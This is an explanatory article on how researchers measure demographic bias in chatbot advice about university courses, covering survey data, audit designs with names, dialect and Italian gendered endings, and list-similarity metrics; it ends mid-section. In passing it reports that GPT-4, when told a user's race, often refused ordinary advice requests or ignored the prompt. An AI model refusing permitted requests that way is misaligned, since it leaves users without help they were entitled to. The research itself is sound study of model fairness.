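# Demographic bias in language models that recommend courses and universities, and how it is measured

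## What does it mean for a chatbot's study advice to be biased?

Students use chatbots such as ChatGPT to work out what to study and where to apply, and two students who send the same request can get different lists of courses. Some of this variation is random, because a chatbot rarely answers a question twice in the same words. Some can also depend on the group a student belongs to, or seems to belong to. In Italian, a young man calls himself *studente* and a young woman *studentessa*, and that ending alone can change the courses a chatbot suggests. Researchers call this second kind of variation demographic bias. They also use "bias" for several related things, so two studies can reach different conclusions about whether a model is biased simply because they measured different ones.

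### How many students ask

*How AI is influencing students' university decisions* (Seith, 2026) reports research finding that AI has influenced the university decisions of nearly a quarter of students at international schools. That figure may cover more than chatbot advice. School leaders in the article describe a growing fear of "useless degrees" that don't lead to a job, and AI has influenced a student who drops a subject because of that fear, even if she never asked a chatbot about it.

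Surveys that ask about the search itself are easier to interpret. UCAS, the charity that handles applications to British universities, surveyed more than 4,000 registered students online in November 2025 for *The Role of AI in Student Decision Making* (2026). Of these students, 88% used AI, and 48% of those users had used it to explore courses, universities or student life, which is about 42% of all respondents. Wonkhe's *Three ways prospective students are using AI when applying to higher education* reports that 43% of respondents went first to university websites and only 13% to chatbots. Only 10% of the AI users trusted AI with important decisions.

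The American figure is similar. EAB, an education company that advises colleges, surveyed more than 5,000 high school students in October and November 2025. *Nearly half of high school students now use AI in college search* (eSchool News, 2026) reports that 46% used AI tools in their college search, up from 26% that spring, and that 18% had dropped a college because of something they learned that way. Education Week (2026) reported that a third said their AI research had raised their interest in a particular college. British students seem more guarded, since only 8% of those who used AI for this purpose told UCAS that a negative answer would make them drop a university. But UCAS's question was hypothetical, whereas EAB asked about colleges students had already dropped.

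Estimates of how many students going abroad use AI to choose where to study vary widely. *The ChatGPT Generation* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that 17% of more than 1,600 newly enrolled international students in the United States and Britain, surveyed in September 2025, had used AI in their initial search. The education company IDP surveyed almost 8,000 students in July and August 2025, and *AI Enters the Chat* (Mulder, 2025) reports that more than half of the prospective students among them planned to use AI to help them decide. Timing may partly explain the gap. O'Brien's respondents had finished their search, some presumably long before, while IDP's prospective students, who numbered about 2,400 according to *Multiple possibilities now the norm for student globetrotters* (Times Higher Education, 2025), were still choosing.

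The highest figure comes from China, where students choose universities after the *gaokao*, the national entrance exam. *AI plays growing role in college applications after gaokao* (Zhang, 2026) cites a claim by iiMedia Research that 78.4% of candidates had used AI to search for universities or draft application plans. Zhang gives no sample size, so this figure deserves less weight than the British and American ones. There is little doubt that use is growing, though. *How AI is changing the way China's students select a university degree* (He, 2026) describes millions of families who turned to AI that summer for advice that teachers, relatives and consultants used to give.

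### How a model produces a recommendation

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. The model receives a prompt, which is all the text available to it at that moment. It assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every *token*, a word or a piece of one), draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Write *x* for the prompt and *y₁, y₂, …, yₙ* for the words of the answer. The probability of the whole answer is then

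P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

In the formula, *x* includes the student's question, the name in the greeting, the spelling and the remark about a weekend job, with no separate term for the request. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) starts its study of chatbots from the observation that the request, incidental details and wording can all affect the recommendation, because the model samples its answer conditioned on the whole prompt.

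Suppose that in the training text, women students appear more often near the words "nursing" and "teaching". A feminine word ending in the prompt can then slightly raise the probability of those words when the model names a course. Once "nursing" is on the list, the model uses it to help predict the next item, so a small early change can affect the rest of the list. This can happen without anyone writing a rule about gender. Later training can weaken or strengthen such associations.

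A conventional recommender system, such as one on a shopping or streaming site, has a fixed catalogue and a record of what each user clicked on, bought or finished. It uses that record to score each item for a given user, then displays the highest-scoring items. Such a system can also be biased. If women clicked on nursing courses more often in the past, the scores will reflect that. But an investigator can list the inputs and use the scores to see where nursing ranked for each user. A language model, by contrast, has no catalogue unless someone connects it to one. It can name any course, including one that does not exist, and the explanations it gives may vary as well. Investigators usually learn what it tends to recommend by asking it many times.

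### Cues, baselines and whose fairness is at stake

A *demographic cue* is anything in a conversation that states or suggests the user's group, such as a name, a gendered word ending, a nationality or a dialect. A *baseline prompt* is the same request without the cue, used for comparison. Kantharuban and colleagues give the example of an American high school student asking which universities to consider. The chatbot answered the baseline prompt with prestigious institutions that historically admitted mostly white students. When the student added that they were Black, it recommended historically Black colleges and universities, which were founded before 1964 to educate Black Americans. When the student instead mentioned volunteering with an organisation that mainly serves Black communities, without stating their race, the recommendations shifted to match the race the model had inferred.

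Cues can also reach the model without the student typing them that day. ChatGPT can store a user's name from an earlier chat, and Inflection's chatbot, Pi, asks every user for a first name. A girl aged 16 or 17 told UCAS she had asked AI, "Based on everything you know about me, where should I apply for university?" That question invites the model to use any information it has about her, and she may have had no clear idea what that included.

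Most older research on fairness in algorithms concerned people whom a system judges, such as loan applicants, defendants awaiting sentence, and job candidates whose CVs a program screens. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study by OpenAI of six of its own models, calls fairness toward such people *third-person fairness* and fairness toward the person using the chatbot *first-person fairness*. A student who asks a chatbot where to apply has a first-person interest in fairness. The student's interest would be third-person if an admissions office asked a model to rank their application.

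The distinction affects what researchers can measure. When a system accepts or rejects people, they can check *statistical parity*, meaning that each group receives favourable decisions at the same rate. A list of six suggested degrees contains no favourable decision to count, so first-person studies compare open-ended text. Some study advice falls between the two. When a parent asks on behalf of a child, the user is not the prospective student, and the cue about the child is in the request itself. Eloundou and colleagues mention the similar case of a user writing a reference letter for somebody else.

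### Four meanings of "bias"

In the broadest sense, bias is a **difference between groups**, meaning that the mix of answers to the same request changes when the cue changes. Formally, P(answer | r, c) ≠ P(answer | r, c′), where *r* is the request and *c* and *c′* are two cues. Such a difference may be harmless or even useful. Nationality affects fees and visas, so a chatbot that ignored it would give some students bad advice. The case is less clear for names, and Eloundou and colleagues give arguments on both sides. A name is an unreliable guide to anyone's group, which is a reason to disregard it, but tailoring answers to names might still serve users better on average, which is a reason to allow it in some contexts.

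A **stereotyped difference** is narrower, covering only answers that differ in the direction of a common generalisation about the group. Eloundou and colleagues give the example of a model that advises Mary to be a nurse and John to be a doctor after the same query. People vary in which differences they consider stereotyped. The OpenAI team used a language model to judge them and compared its ratings with those of human raters. The two sets of ratings correlated strongly for gender stereotypes and more weakly for racial ones, so the study's racial results are less reliable.

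Bias can also mean a **worse answer for one group**, which a study can only measure against a standard of quality. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) used how well the recommended programmes fit the student's stated interests. Llama and Gemma, models from Meta and Google, matched the interests of male profiles better than those of female profiles, and Gemma did worst for transgender profiles. A transgender user who asked for computer science was more likely to receive off-target suggestions such as social work. Eloundou and colleagues found no significant difference between men and women in the accuracy or clarity of answers from OpenAI's models. These findings could both hold even for the same model, because an answer can be accurate and clear about a degree the student never asked for.

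The last meaning concerns prompts with no cue at all. A model still has to recommend something, and its **default** may suit one group better than others. Kantharuban and colleagues tested seven chatbot models from 2024, among them GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since replaced. They looked up the racial make-up of each recommended university in US government statistics. For White users the White share of the student body stayed fairly stable whether or not the prompt revealed their race, and it lay close to the share for baseline prompts. For other users the lists moved away from the baseline as the cue became more explicit. A White student could leave race out and get much the same list, while other students had to reveal more to get a list that matched them as closely. (This counts a larger share of one's own group as a better match, which a particular applicant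 may not accept.)

A little probability theory helps to explain where a default comes from. For an ideal predictor, the answer to a baseline prompt is a weighted average over the groups that might have written it:

P(answer | r) = Σ P(c | r) × P(answer | r, c)

The sum runs over groups *c*, and each weight P(c | r) is the probability that a member of that group wrote the request. If one group wrote most such requests in the training text, its typical answer dominates the average. Real models only approximate this average, and later training alters their answers, but the formula helps explain why deleting every demographic cue from a prompt does not produce a neutral answer.

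A model can be biased in one of these senses and entirely unbiased in another. If a model ignored all cues about students and recommended the same expensive, distant universities to everyone, a comparison between groups would find no difference, but the list would still suit richer students better. Whether a given bias does harm is a separate question. It can do so by demeaning a group (representational harm) or by depriving it of opportunities (allocational harm).

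### Why one pair of answers proves nothing

People often illustrate chatbot bias with two screenshots, one answer to a woman and one to a man, but Eloundou and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from one or two responses. In one of their examples, they asked GPT-4o mini "What is 44:4" before it had gone through reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that steers a model toward preferred answers. The model gave a user named Melissa an explanation about the ratio of adults to infants, and a user named Anthony one about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The difference looks like a stereotype, but both answers were wrong, and the finished model gave both users the same answer, 11.

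A single pair of answers, one to a man and one to a woman, is weak evidence of gender bias. Suppose a model recommends engineering in half of its answers, whatever the user's gender. If a tester sends the same request once as a man and once as a woman, there is a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) that only the man's list will include engineering. That pair will look sexist even though the model has no gender bias in recommending engineering. There is also a 25% chance that only the woman's list will include it, and a 50% chance that both lists will include it or both will omit it.

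Now suppose the model does favour men, and recommends engineering in 60% of its answers to men and 50% of its answers to women. The stereotyped pattern then appears in 30% of pairs (0.6 × 0.5) and its reverse in 20% (0.4 × 0.5). Half the pairs still agree, as before, so two matching answers are no evidence of fairness either. The bias shows only in the gap between 30% and 20%, which equals the ten-point difference in how often the model recommends engineering to men and women. Eloundou and colleagues therefore report the rate of stereotypes minus the rate of reverse stereotypes.

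Detecting a ten-point gap takes a lot of answers. With 100 answers per gender, the measured difference would typically be off by about seven points through chance alone, which is too much to distinguish the gap from zero with confidence. With 400 per gender, the typical error falls to about three and a half points, and the gap begins to be distinguishable from zero.

Repeating a query many times measures bias more precisely, but only for that wording of the query. One query in a public collection of chats asked for 5 projects for "ECE", which can stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT sometimes suggested educational projects and sometimes engineering ones, in proportions that differed between two user names. When Eloundou and colleagues replaced "5" with "some", the proportions became the same for both names.

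## How do researchers test whether a demographic cue changes the advice?

Researchers send a model the same request several times, change only the demographic cue, and compare the replies. Social scientists first used this method on employers and landlords. The request has to stay the same because men and women who use chatbots may ask for different things, which could also explain a difference in how often a model recommends engineering to each group.

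### From job applications to prompts

In the older form of the method, researchers trained a white actor and a Black or Hispanic actor for days to dress and speak alike, then sent both to apply for the same job. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, pointed out that no training makes two people identical, and that the actors knew what the study was for. They instead ran a *correspondence experiment*, in which employers receive only written applications and a researcher can put any name on any CV.

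Between July 2001 and May 2002, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented CVs, usually four to an employer. They randomly gave half the CVs distinctively white names, such as Emily Walsh, and half distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha Washington. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names, a difference about as large as the effect of eight extra years of experience. Most individual employers showed no gap, because 83% of the advertisements produced no callbacks at all. The overall gap arose because 8.4% of the advertisements favoured white applicants and only 3.5% favoured Black applicants.

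Researchers can draw a causal conclusion because they assign names to CVs at random. Employers know more about real applicants than researchers do, so a gap between real Black and white applicants might reflect something on the CVs that researchers didn't record. Random assignment makes strong and weak CVs equally likely to carry either name, so only the name differs on average.

A language model permits an even stricter comparison. An employer who received the same CV a hundred times under two names would notice, but a model with no memory between requests starts afresh each time. The researcher can therefore send every request with every cue. With *r* for a request, *c* and *c′* for two cues, and *a* for an outcome such as "the list includes engineering", the effect of the cue over *N* requests is

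Δ = (1/N) × Σ [P(a | r, c) − P(a | r, c′)]

The sum is over the requests. Each *r* is the same on both sides of the minus sign, so Δ is the effect of swapping one cue for the other. Researchers need to repeat the requests only to estimate the probabilities. The measured effect holds for those requests, those cues and that version of the model.

In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) put 42 prompts to language models under 40 names, 100 times each. They note that their audit identifies the effect of names but does not directly identify the effect of race. They compare the result to "disparate impact" in American law, where a rule that never mentions race still harms one racial group more than others. Whether such a rule is unlawful depends partly on whether someone can justify it, which the audit doesn't determine.

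Hiring studies can keep the 2004 design almost unchanged. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) gives each model 24,024 pairs of CVs and reports the callback gap in percentage points. Testing advice takes more work because a list of recommended courses has no callback to count.

### An audit of course advice, step by step

*Beyond Names* (Benedetto, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) audited the university courses that eleven commercial models suggested to Italian students. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and newer ones have since surpassed all of them.

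The researchers began with a fixed request in which a student has to choose a degree, does not know where to start, and wants a bulleted list of five Italian degree courses. The prompt gives no grades, interests or home town, so the demographic cue is the only background information the model has about the student.

The prompts indicated gender through word endings, using *studente* and *studentessa* as well as *indeciso* and *indecisa*, the masculine and feminine forms of "undecided". The team also included two gender-neutral forms, which some Italians write by replacing the ending with an asterisk or a schwa (ə). They marked the noun, the adjective or both, which made twelve prompts, and added a baseline prompt with no gendered word. A further set of prompts included first names from the ten most common for newborn girls and the ten most common for newborn boys in Italy.

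The researchers then wrote each prompt in the first person ("I am a student"), the second ("You are a student") and the third ("My daughter"), because an effect that appears in only one phrasing may be caused by the phrasing rather than the demographic cue.

They then ran each prompt without names ten times, and each prompt with names three times, at each of three settings of *temperature*, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. This made 6,570 requests in total. Each model received 270 masculine and 270 feminine requests without names. The number of independent answers is smaller, because at temperature zero a model nearly always picks the most probable word, so ten repetitions produce much the same list.

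The team used search patterns to extract the course titles from the replies and discarded the surrounding text. This makes thousands of replies comparable, but the audit would miss a case where a model recommended engineering to both students and warned only the woman that it was demanding.

The titles still vary too much to count, so the team assigned each to one of the 14 disciplinary sectors that Italy's education ministry uses. This step involves judgement, and the taxonomy affects which differences the audit can detect. The ministry does not class medicine as a STEM subject (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), so a woman who is offered medicine where a man is offered engineering is counted as getting one fewer STEM course. In one pair of replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the man's list had medicine where the woman's had nursing. Both presumably fall under medical sciences,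 so a count by sector would show no difference.

Finally, they compared the masculine, feminine and neutral lists with each other and with the baseline lists, using the measures in the next section. The baseline helps show which group's advice changed. If the masculine lists resemble the baseline and the feminine lists don't, the feminine ending caused most of the difference between them. Italian complicates this a little because speakers also use the masculine for a person whose gender they don't know, so a masculine prompt may partly act as a second baseline.

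### Choosing a cue

Benedetto and colleagues could signal gender through word endings because they worked in Italian. Researchers working in English need other cues, and each cue tests something slightly different.

| Cue | Example | What a difference in advice shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | "I am Black" | The model responds to the category itself | Whether it applied a stereotype or took the statement as a request |
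| First name | Sofia, Leonardo | A name changes the advice though the user asked for no tailoring | Which of the things a name suggests made the difference |
| Grammatical gender | *studente*, *studentessa* | One word ending is enough | How the model treats languages without such endings, and groups other than gender |
| Organisation or hobby | Volunteering with a group that serves Black communities | An ordinary personal detail changes the advice | Whether the model reacted to the supposed race or to the interest |
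| Dialect | African American English | The way a student writes changes the advice | Whether race, informality or the altered sentences mattered |
| Stored profile | A saved note of the user's name or race | Old information affects a new request | Whether the commercial app stores and uses it in the same way |

Organisations and hobbies are especially hard to interpret as demographic cues. Bertrand and Mullainathan considered showing race through membership of a minority group but decided against it because they felt membership might convey more than race. Similarly, a student who mentions volunteering may want a university with good community programmes. Kantharuban and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the baseline user a similar but vaguer detail, such as "I play sports" instead of "I play football". They also drew up their lists of hobbies, organisations and dialect features by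 asking each model what it associated with each racial group, then pruned the lists by hand. This is a good way to test whether a model's associations affect its advice, but a poor way to estimate how often this happens to students, because their hobbies don't come from such a list.

Until recently, most researchers used one cue to represent a whole demographic group. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested this practice by comparing several cues across 14.8 million prompts asking for advice about health, pay and the law. They signalled that a user was Black or white, and male or female, through a first name, a stated identity or an earlier conversation. They also used dialect to signal race. Names and stated identities appeared in a line at the top of the prompt, formatted like a saved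 memory. The models were GPT-5.2 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo2 7B.

In eight of the nine combinations of advice type and model (three of each), for race and again for gender, at least two cues led to clearly opposite conclusions about which group fared better. An audit with a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender. Results from names rarely differed from the majority, but results from dialect did in six of the nine combinations for race. The choice of cue also affected replies more than the group it signalled. Replies shifted from the baseline almost identically when the same kind of cue signalled Black or white users (a correlation of about 0.98), but the shifts were much less alike when different kinds of cue signalled the same group (about 0.66).

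Models do not always connect a cue with the group it is meant to signal. Tonneau and colleagues asked models to guess each user's race, with "unknown" as a permitted answer. When the prompt stated that the user was Black, GPT-5.2 guessed correctly 99% of the time. It guessed "Black" for only 9% to 36% of users with distinctively Black names, depending on the list of names, and for about 10% of those who wrote in African American English. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, by Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, reports far better recognition. The eight models it tested usually identified the applicant's race and gender as intended more than 90% of the time. The applications in that study included surnames, pronouns and titles, and the researchers asked directly for the applicant's race, which probably accounts for much of the difference. A model that can infer race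 from a name when asked may not do so while answering another question.

Dialect can change a model's advice even when the model doesn't identify the user's race. OLMo2 never guessed that a user writing in African American English was Black, yet dialect changed its advice more than any other model's. The language itself must have caused the change, so a developer who removed the model's assumptions about race would not fix the problem.

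None of these prompts concerned courses or universities, so the rate of reversals may be different there. Still, if an audit of course advice uses only names as cues, it is safest to interpret its results as findings about names. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues that real users produce, reporting the results for each separately, and checking beforehand what else each cue changes. They also caution that GPT-5.2 may behave differently in an app, where the company adds its own instructions and filters, than through the programming interface they used.

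### What else a name suggests

A name can suggest class as well as race, which worried sociologists long before anyone audited a chatbot. Bertrand and Mullainathan examined this problem in their study of employer callbacks. Using Massachusetts birth records, they found that 92% of babies with the white women's names in their study had mothers who had finished high school, against 61% for the Black women's names, so employers might have been reacting to class. But within each group, applicants whose names were associated with better-educated mothers did not get more callbacks, and a better address helped Black applicants no more than white ones. The comparison of names is a fairly weak test because each group had only nine names.

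Models make similar associations, to differing degrees. *AgentFairBench* (2026) asked four models to describe the people behind a set of names. All four identified the intended race every time. One model associated 93% of the Black names with lower status, while Alibaba's Qwen associated none of them with it. Some models also rated Black names as less familiar, which might itself affect their advice. Separating the effect of race from that of class would require names that suggest different races but the same status.

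A name can also suggest a person's age, because names go in and out of fashion. A model that took a prospective student for a 45-year-old might reasonably suggest evening classes. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests for age associations by asking models to supply a name for someone who is about to start high school, or who has just turned 45. Religious associations are harder to remove, since a name such as Mohammed or Fatima suggests a faith as well as a family's origins.

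Researchers can reduce these problems by using many names and checking how people or models perceive them. Bertrand and Mullainathan asked 30 people in Chicago about each name and dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in birth records but which many people did not recognise as such. Salinas and colleagues took their 40 names from an existing survey of this kind. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), an audit of how models assess start-up founders, uses only three names for each combination of gender and origin, and acknowledges that it did not check how anyone perceives them. The audit sent each version of the prompt 25 times. More repetitions would measure how the models treat those names more precisely, but would not show whether the models treat other names of the same gender and origin in the same way.

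If Lakisha gets a worse list, it may make no difference to her whether the model associated her name with poverty or with something else. The distinction matters to anyone trying to explain or remove the bias.

### Does the test resemble real advice?

Stating an identity outright avoids the ambiguity of names, but it can be unclear whether the student wants tailored advice, since students may mention being Black only when they think it is relevant. Kantharuban and colleagues used the wording "keep in mind, I am Black", which is close to an instruction. They treat it as a sign that the user would welcome tailoring, so a changed list is not automatically a fault. Stating an identity can also hide bias. Salinas and colleagues avoided it because GPT-4, when told a person's race, often refused to answer or gave a reply that ignored the rest of the prompt.

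Subtler cues solve both problems, but a null result with one of them is only weak evidence that a model is unbiased. Gaebler and colleagues imagine a hiring model that never sees names or pronouns. A name audit would correctly find no effect, but the model could still infer applicants' race and gender from other details. When the researchers removed names and pronouns from real applications, models could still do this accurately.

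Another complaint is that audit prompts contain too little information. Many students mention a favourite subject, their grades or a budget. Benedetto and colleagues left such details out to isolate the effect of gender, and they accept that their audit cannot show whether a stated interest would outweigh the bias. Kantharuban and colleagues instead varied test scores, budgets and preferences across their prompts. The complaint is partly fair, because a model with little other information may rely more on a stereotype, and a later section covers that evidence. But some students do write very short requests. The girl who asked AI where to apply "based on everything you know about me" gave no more detail than the Italian prompts do.

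The format of the answer can matter as much as the content of the question. Salinas and colleagues asked for numbers, and Tonneau and colleagues for a number or a yes or no, because such answers are easy to compare, but students usually want a discussion. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran on hiring, lending and medical triage, in which the applications differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. But switching between rating applicants singly and ranking them together had effects about as large as the demographic ones. Kantharuban and colleagues, however, found the same trends when they stopped requiring a fixed format, and Tonneau and colleagues cite two studies of open-ended answers in which the choice of cue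 mattered, as it did in their own. Restricting the answers therefore doesn't seem to create these effects, though it may well change their size.

Wording is the most troublesome of these problems, because nobody can test every way of asking. The Italian audit used a 15-point scale to score how strongly each list favoured STEM. Masculine and feminine lists differed by an average of 0.50 points when the prompt was in the first person and 2.62 when it was in the second. The second-person prompt addresses the model as the student and asks which courses it is considering, so it calls for role-play more than advice. Pooling all three perspectives gives a difference of 1.20, more than twice the figure for the first-person prompts that a student would type.

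Other results change less when the prompt is reworded. Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-4 produce four new versions of their prompt by translating it into a foreign language and back, and the differences between groups in GPT-3.5's ratings barely changed. But they note that their models slightly favoured women and minorities, while some other hiring studies found the opposite, so a result that holds across rewordings of one task can still reverse in another. Researchers can account for the effect of wording by treating prompt wordings as a sample, as they do names, and reporting how much the result varies among them.

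### Can anyone vary sex or race alone?

All of these objections assume that a careful enough experiment could change a student's sex or race and nothing else. Some philosophers and legal scholars deny that such a change makes sense, and they reject the causal notion of discrimination behind audit studies. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) calls audit studies a widely accepted gold standard and traces that causal notion into American law and research on fair algorithms. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, says this model of discrimination is wrong. On this view, "discrimination" is like "cruelty", a word that both describes and condemns an act, so researchers cannot detect it by causal measurement without also making a moral argument and explaining what the social categories are.

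Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) illustrate the point with university admissions in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*. In the 1970s, Berkeley's graduate school admitted 44% of its male applicants and 35% of its female ones. The gap vanished within individual departments, because more women had applied to the departments that were hardest to enter. Researchers using a standard causal analysis treat sex as one cause of the choice of department and possibly a separate, direct cause of the admissions decision. They then ask what would happen if sex changed while the department stayed the same. This requires that each causal link can change without affecting the others, a condition known as *modularity*.

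Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that social categories fail this condition, using religion as an example. Suppose all Catholics gave up Sunday Mass and went to synagogue on Saturdays. Modularity would require "Catholic" to keep its meaning and all its other effects. But Mass is part of what Catholicism is, rather than an effect of it. Similarly, they say, the association of mathematics with men is part of what being a man or a woman means in our society, so there is no separate "sex" whose effect an experiment could measure. They think most interpretations of the classic audit study make the same mistake.

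The objection applies directly to course advice, because the outcome is a choice of subject. A list of recommended courses that steers women away from engineering repeats one of the associations that, on this account, make up the category.

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that audits change a *signal* of race, not race itself. They set the signal to what it would have been had the person belonged to another group. Similarly, a researcher can test whether buyers pay for authenticity by relabelling a painting and seeing what they offer, even though nobody can turn a forgery into an original. Kohler-Hausmann imagines a society in which commoners step off the pavement for Royals, who wear purple capes. Weinberger grants that lending a commoner a cape would not explain why Royals rank higher, but it would show whether people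 give way to those they take for Royals.

This seems a good defence of audits as tests for unequal treatment, but it depends on the signal conveying the category and little else, which is again the problem with names. It also implies that different signals of the same group should in principle reveal the same effect, provided each captures every way the category influences the decision. Tonneau and colleagues found that different signals often gave opposite results. For language models, then, "the effect of race" may not be a single quantity that a better audit could measure.

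Even if Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, the audit still shows that a student who writes *studentessa* gets a different mix of courses from one who writes *studente* in an otherwise identical message. Establishing this requires no theory of gender. An Italian woman who calls herself a student will normally use the feminine word, so the comparison describes something that can happen to her. The audit cannot establish that the difference is sex discrimination, or that it is wrong. That further judgement matters because, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) observe of studies that measure the effect of perceived race, treating such effects as equivalent to discrimination would allow a study to establish or discredit a claim in court.

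## How are differences between recommendation lists measured?

To show that *studente* and *studentessa* lead to different advice, researchers have to measure how much two lists of courses differ. They use several measures, and each leaves something out, so the same replies can look biased on one and fair on another.

In one example from the Italian audit by Benedetto and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended courses to a man and a woman who were both students. Both lists began with computer engineering, then economics and management. The man's list continued with medicine, communication sciences and biotechnology, and the woman's with nursing, linguistic mediation and psychology.

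### Overlap between two lists

The simplest measure is the *Jaccard coefficient*, which divides the number of items two lists share by the number of different items they contain between them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Italian lists share two courses and contain eight distinct courses in total, so J = 2/8 = 0.25. Identical lists score 1, and lists with nothing in common score 0. J does not fall in equal steps as courses are replaced. Replacing one course out of five lowers it from 1 to 0.67, and replacing a second lowers it to 0.43.

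J does not depend on the order of the courses. If a model gave men and women the same five courses but put engineering first for men and last for women, J would still be 1. It also doesn't reflect how similar two courses are, so medicine and nursing count as no more alike than medicine and law. Comparing sectors instead of course titles would raise the overlap of the Italian lists to about 0.43.

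The result also depends on which lists a study compares. *HALF* (2025), a fairness benchmark, compares each group's list with the list from a baseline prompt and treats a higher overlap as fairer. But two groups' lists can overlap equally with the baseline and still differ greatly from each other. Suppose the baseline list is A, B, C, D, E, a man gets A, B, C, F, G and a woman gets C, D, E, H, I. Each shares three courses with the baseline, a score of 0.43, but their own lists share only one course, a score of 0.11. *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* (2026) therefore compares groups' lists both with a baseline and with each other. It interprets the results as signs of sensitivity to a cue, not as direct evidence of discrimination.

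*HALF* found that refusals artificially lowered some scores, because a model that declines to answer returns an empty list, which overlaps with no other list.

### Scores that give more weight to the top of the list

Students probably pay most attention to the first courses they read. Benedetto and colleagues therefore use a position-weighted score, which they call STEM Magnitude:

STEM Magnitude = Σ wᵢ × STEM(i)

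The sum runs over the five places on the list, with weights *wᵢ* of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. STEM(i) is 1 if the course in place *i* belongs to a STEM sector and 0 otherwise. A list of only STEM courses scores 15. Assuming biotechnology belongs to the biology sector, the two Italian lists score as follows.

| Weight | Man's list | Points | Woman's list | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Computer engineering | 5 | Computer engineering | 5 |
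| 4 | Economics and management | 0 | Economics and management | 0 |
| 3 | Medicine | 0 | Nursing | 0 |
| 2 | Communication sciences | 0 | Linguistic mediation | 0 |
| 1 | Biotechnology | 1 | Psychology | 0 |
| | **Total** | **6** | **Total** | **5** |

Many people would call this pair of lists stereotyped, yet their scores differ by only one point out of 15. The Italian ministry does not count medicine as STEM. It also excludes statistics, which it groups with economics, but includes architecture, which it groups with civil engineering. Counting the whole medical sector as STEM would add three points to both lists, assuming the sector includes nursing, and leave the gap at one. Classifying courses individually, and counting medicine but not nursing as STEM, would widen the gap to four points, with scores of 9 and 5. If medicine stayed outside STEM and biotechnology were classified as agriculture,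 which the ministry does not count as STEM, both lists would score 5.

The score can also be the same for lists that a student would find quite different. A list gets five points if its only STEM course is in first place, or if its only two are in third and fourth. Replacing law with social work doesn't change the score.

Zheng (2024), in *Dissecting Bias of ChatGPT in College Major Recommendations*, used a similar score for lists of ten majors from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, giving the first major a weight of 10 and the last a weight of 1. For students with middling test results, men's lists scored 0.98 and women's 0.77. Zheng concludes that men were roughly 1.25 times as likely to get a STEM recommendation, but the ratio of the scores doesn't measure relative likelihood, because the scores also depend on rank. Moving a STEM major from tenth place to first multiplies its contribution by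 ten, even though the student gets the same majors.

### Comparing many scores at once

An audit produces hundreds of scores per group, and comparing only the averages can miss a good deal. The *earth mover's distance* is the average amount by which one set of scores must be shifted to match the other. For two sets of equal size *n*, a researcher sorts both from lowest to highest, pairs them off and averages the gaps:

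EMD = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Suppose four men's lists have STEM Magnitudes of 6, 6, 9 and 9, and four women's lists have 3, 5, 6 and 6. Pairing the scores in order from lowest to highest gives gaps of 3, 1, 3 and 3, and the distance is the average gap, 2.5. The group averages (7.5 and 5) also differ by 2.5, because the men's score is higher in every pair. But if one group scored 6, 6, 6 and 6 and the other scored 2, 2, 10 and 10, the averages would be equal and the distance would be 4.

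The distance doesn't show which group was offered more STEM, since swapping the men's and women's scores gives 2.5 again. It also doesn't distinguish a small shift in every list from a large shift in a few. In the Italian audit, the overall distance of 1.20 between masculine and feminine lists is slightly more than the effect of moving one STEM course up one place in every list. But about 7% of the feminine lists scored 0 or 1, while the lowest scores in the other groups were typically around 4. Some women therefore got lists with almost no STEM, which is hard to tell from the average of 1.20.

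Zheng applied the same idea to the majors themselves, using distances in meaning from Word2Vec, an older language model that represents words as points in space. Replacing one kind of engineering with another then adds little to the measured difference, while replacing it with social work adds more. This makes up for the main weakness of the Jaccard coefficient, although Word2Vec may have picked up stereotypes from the ordinary text it was trained on. In some score bands, women's lists overlapped significantly less with the baseline than men's did, but the two groups did not differ significantly on the earth mover's distance. One possible explanation is that women often got different majors that were close in meaning to the ones they replaced.

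In the Italian study too, whether gender-neutral word endings protect a student from the feminine pattern depends on the measure. On STEM Magnitude, the lists for neutral endings were much closer to the masculine lists (a distance of 0.33) than to the feminine ones (0.88). Benedetto and colleagues also recorded the place of each of the 14 sectors on every list, then used a statistical technique called principal component analysis to compress the 14 numbers into two. On the main axis of the compressed data, the neutral lists were slightly closer to the feminine lists (0.69) than to the masculine ones (0.86).

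### Who attends the recommended universities

Universities have no equivalent of the STEM label, so Kantharuban and colleagues looked at their students. For a list *R* and a racial group *g*, they calculated

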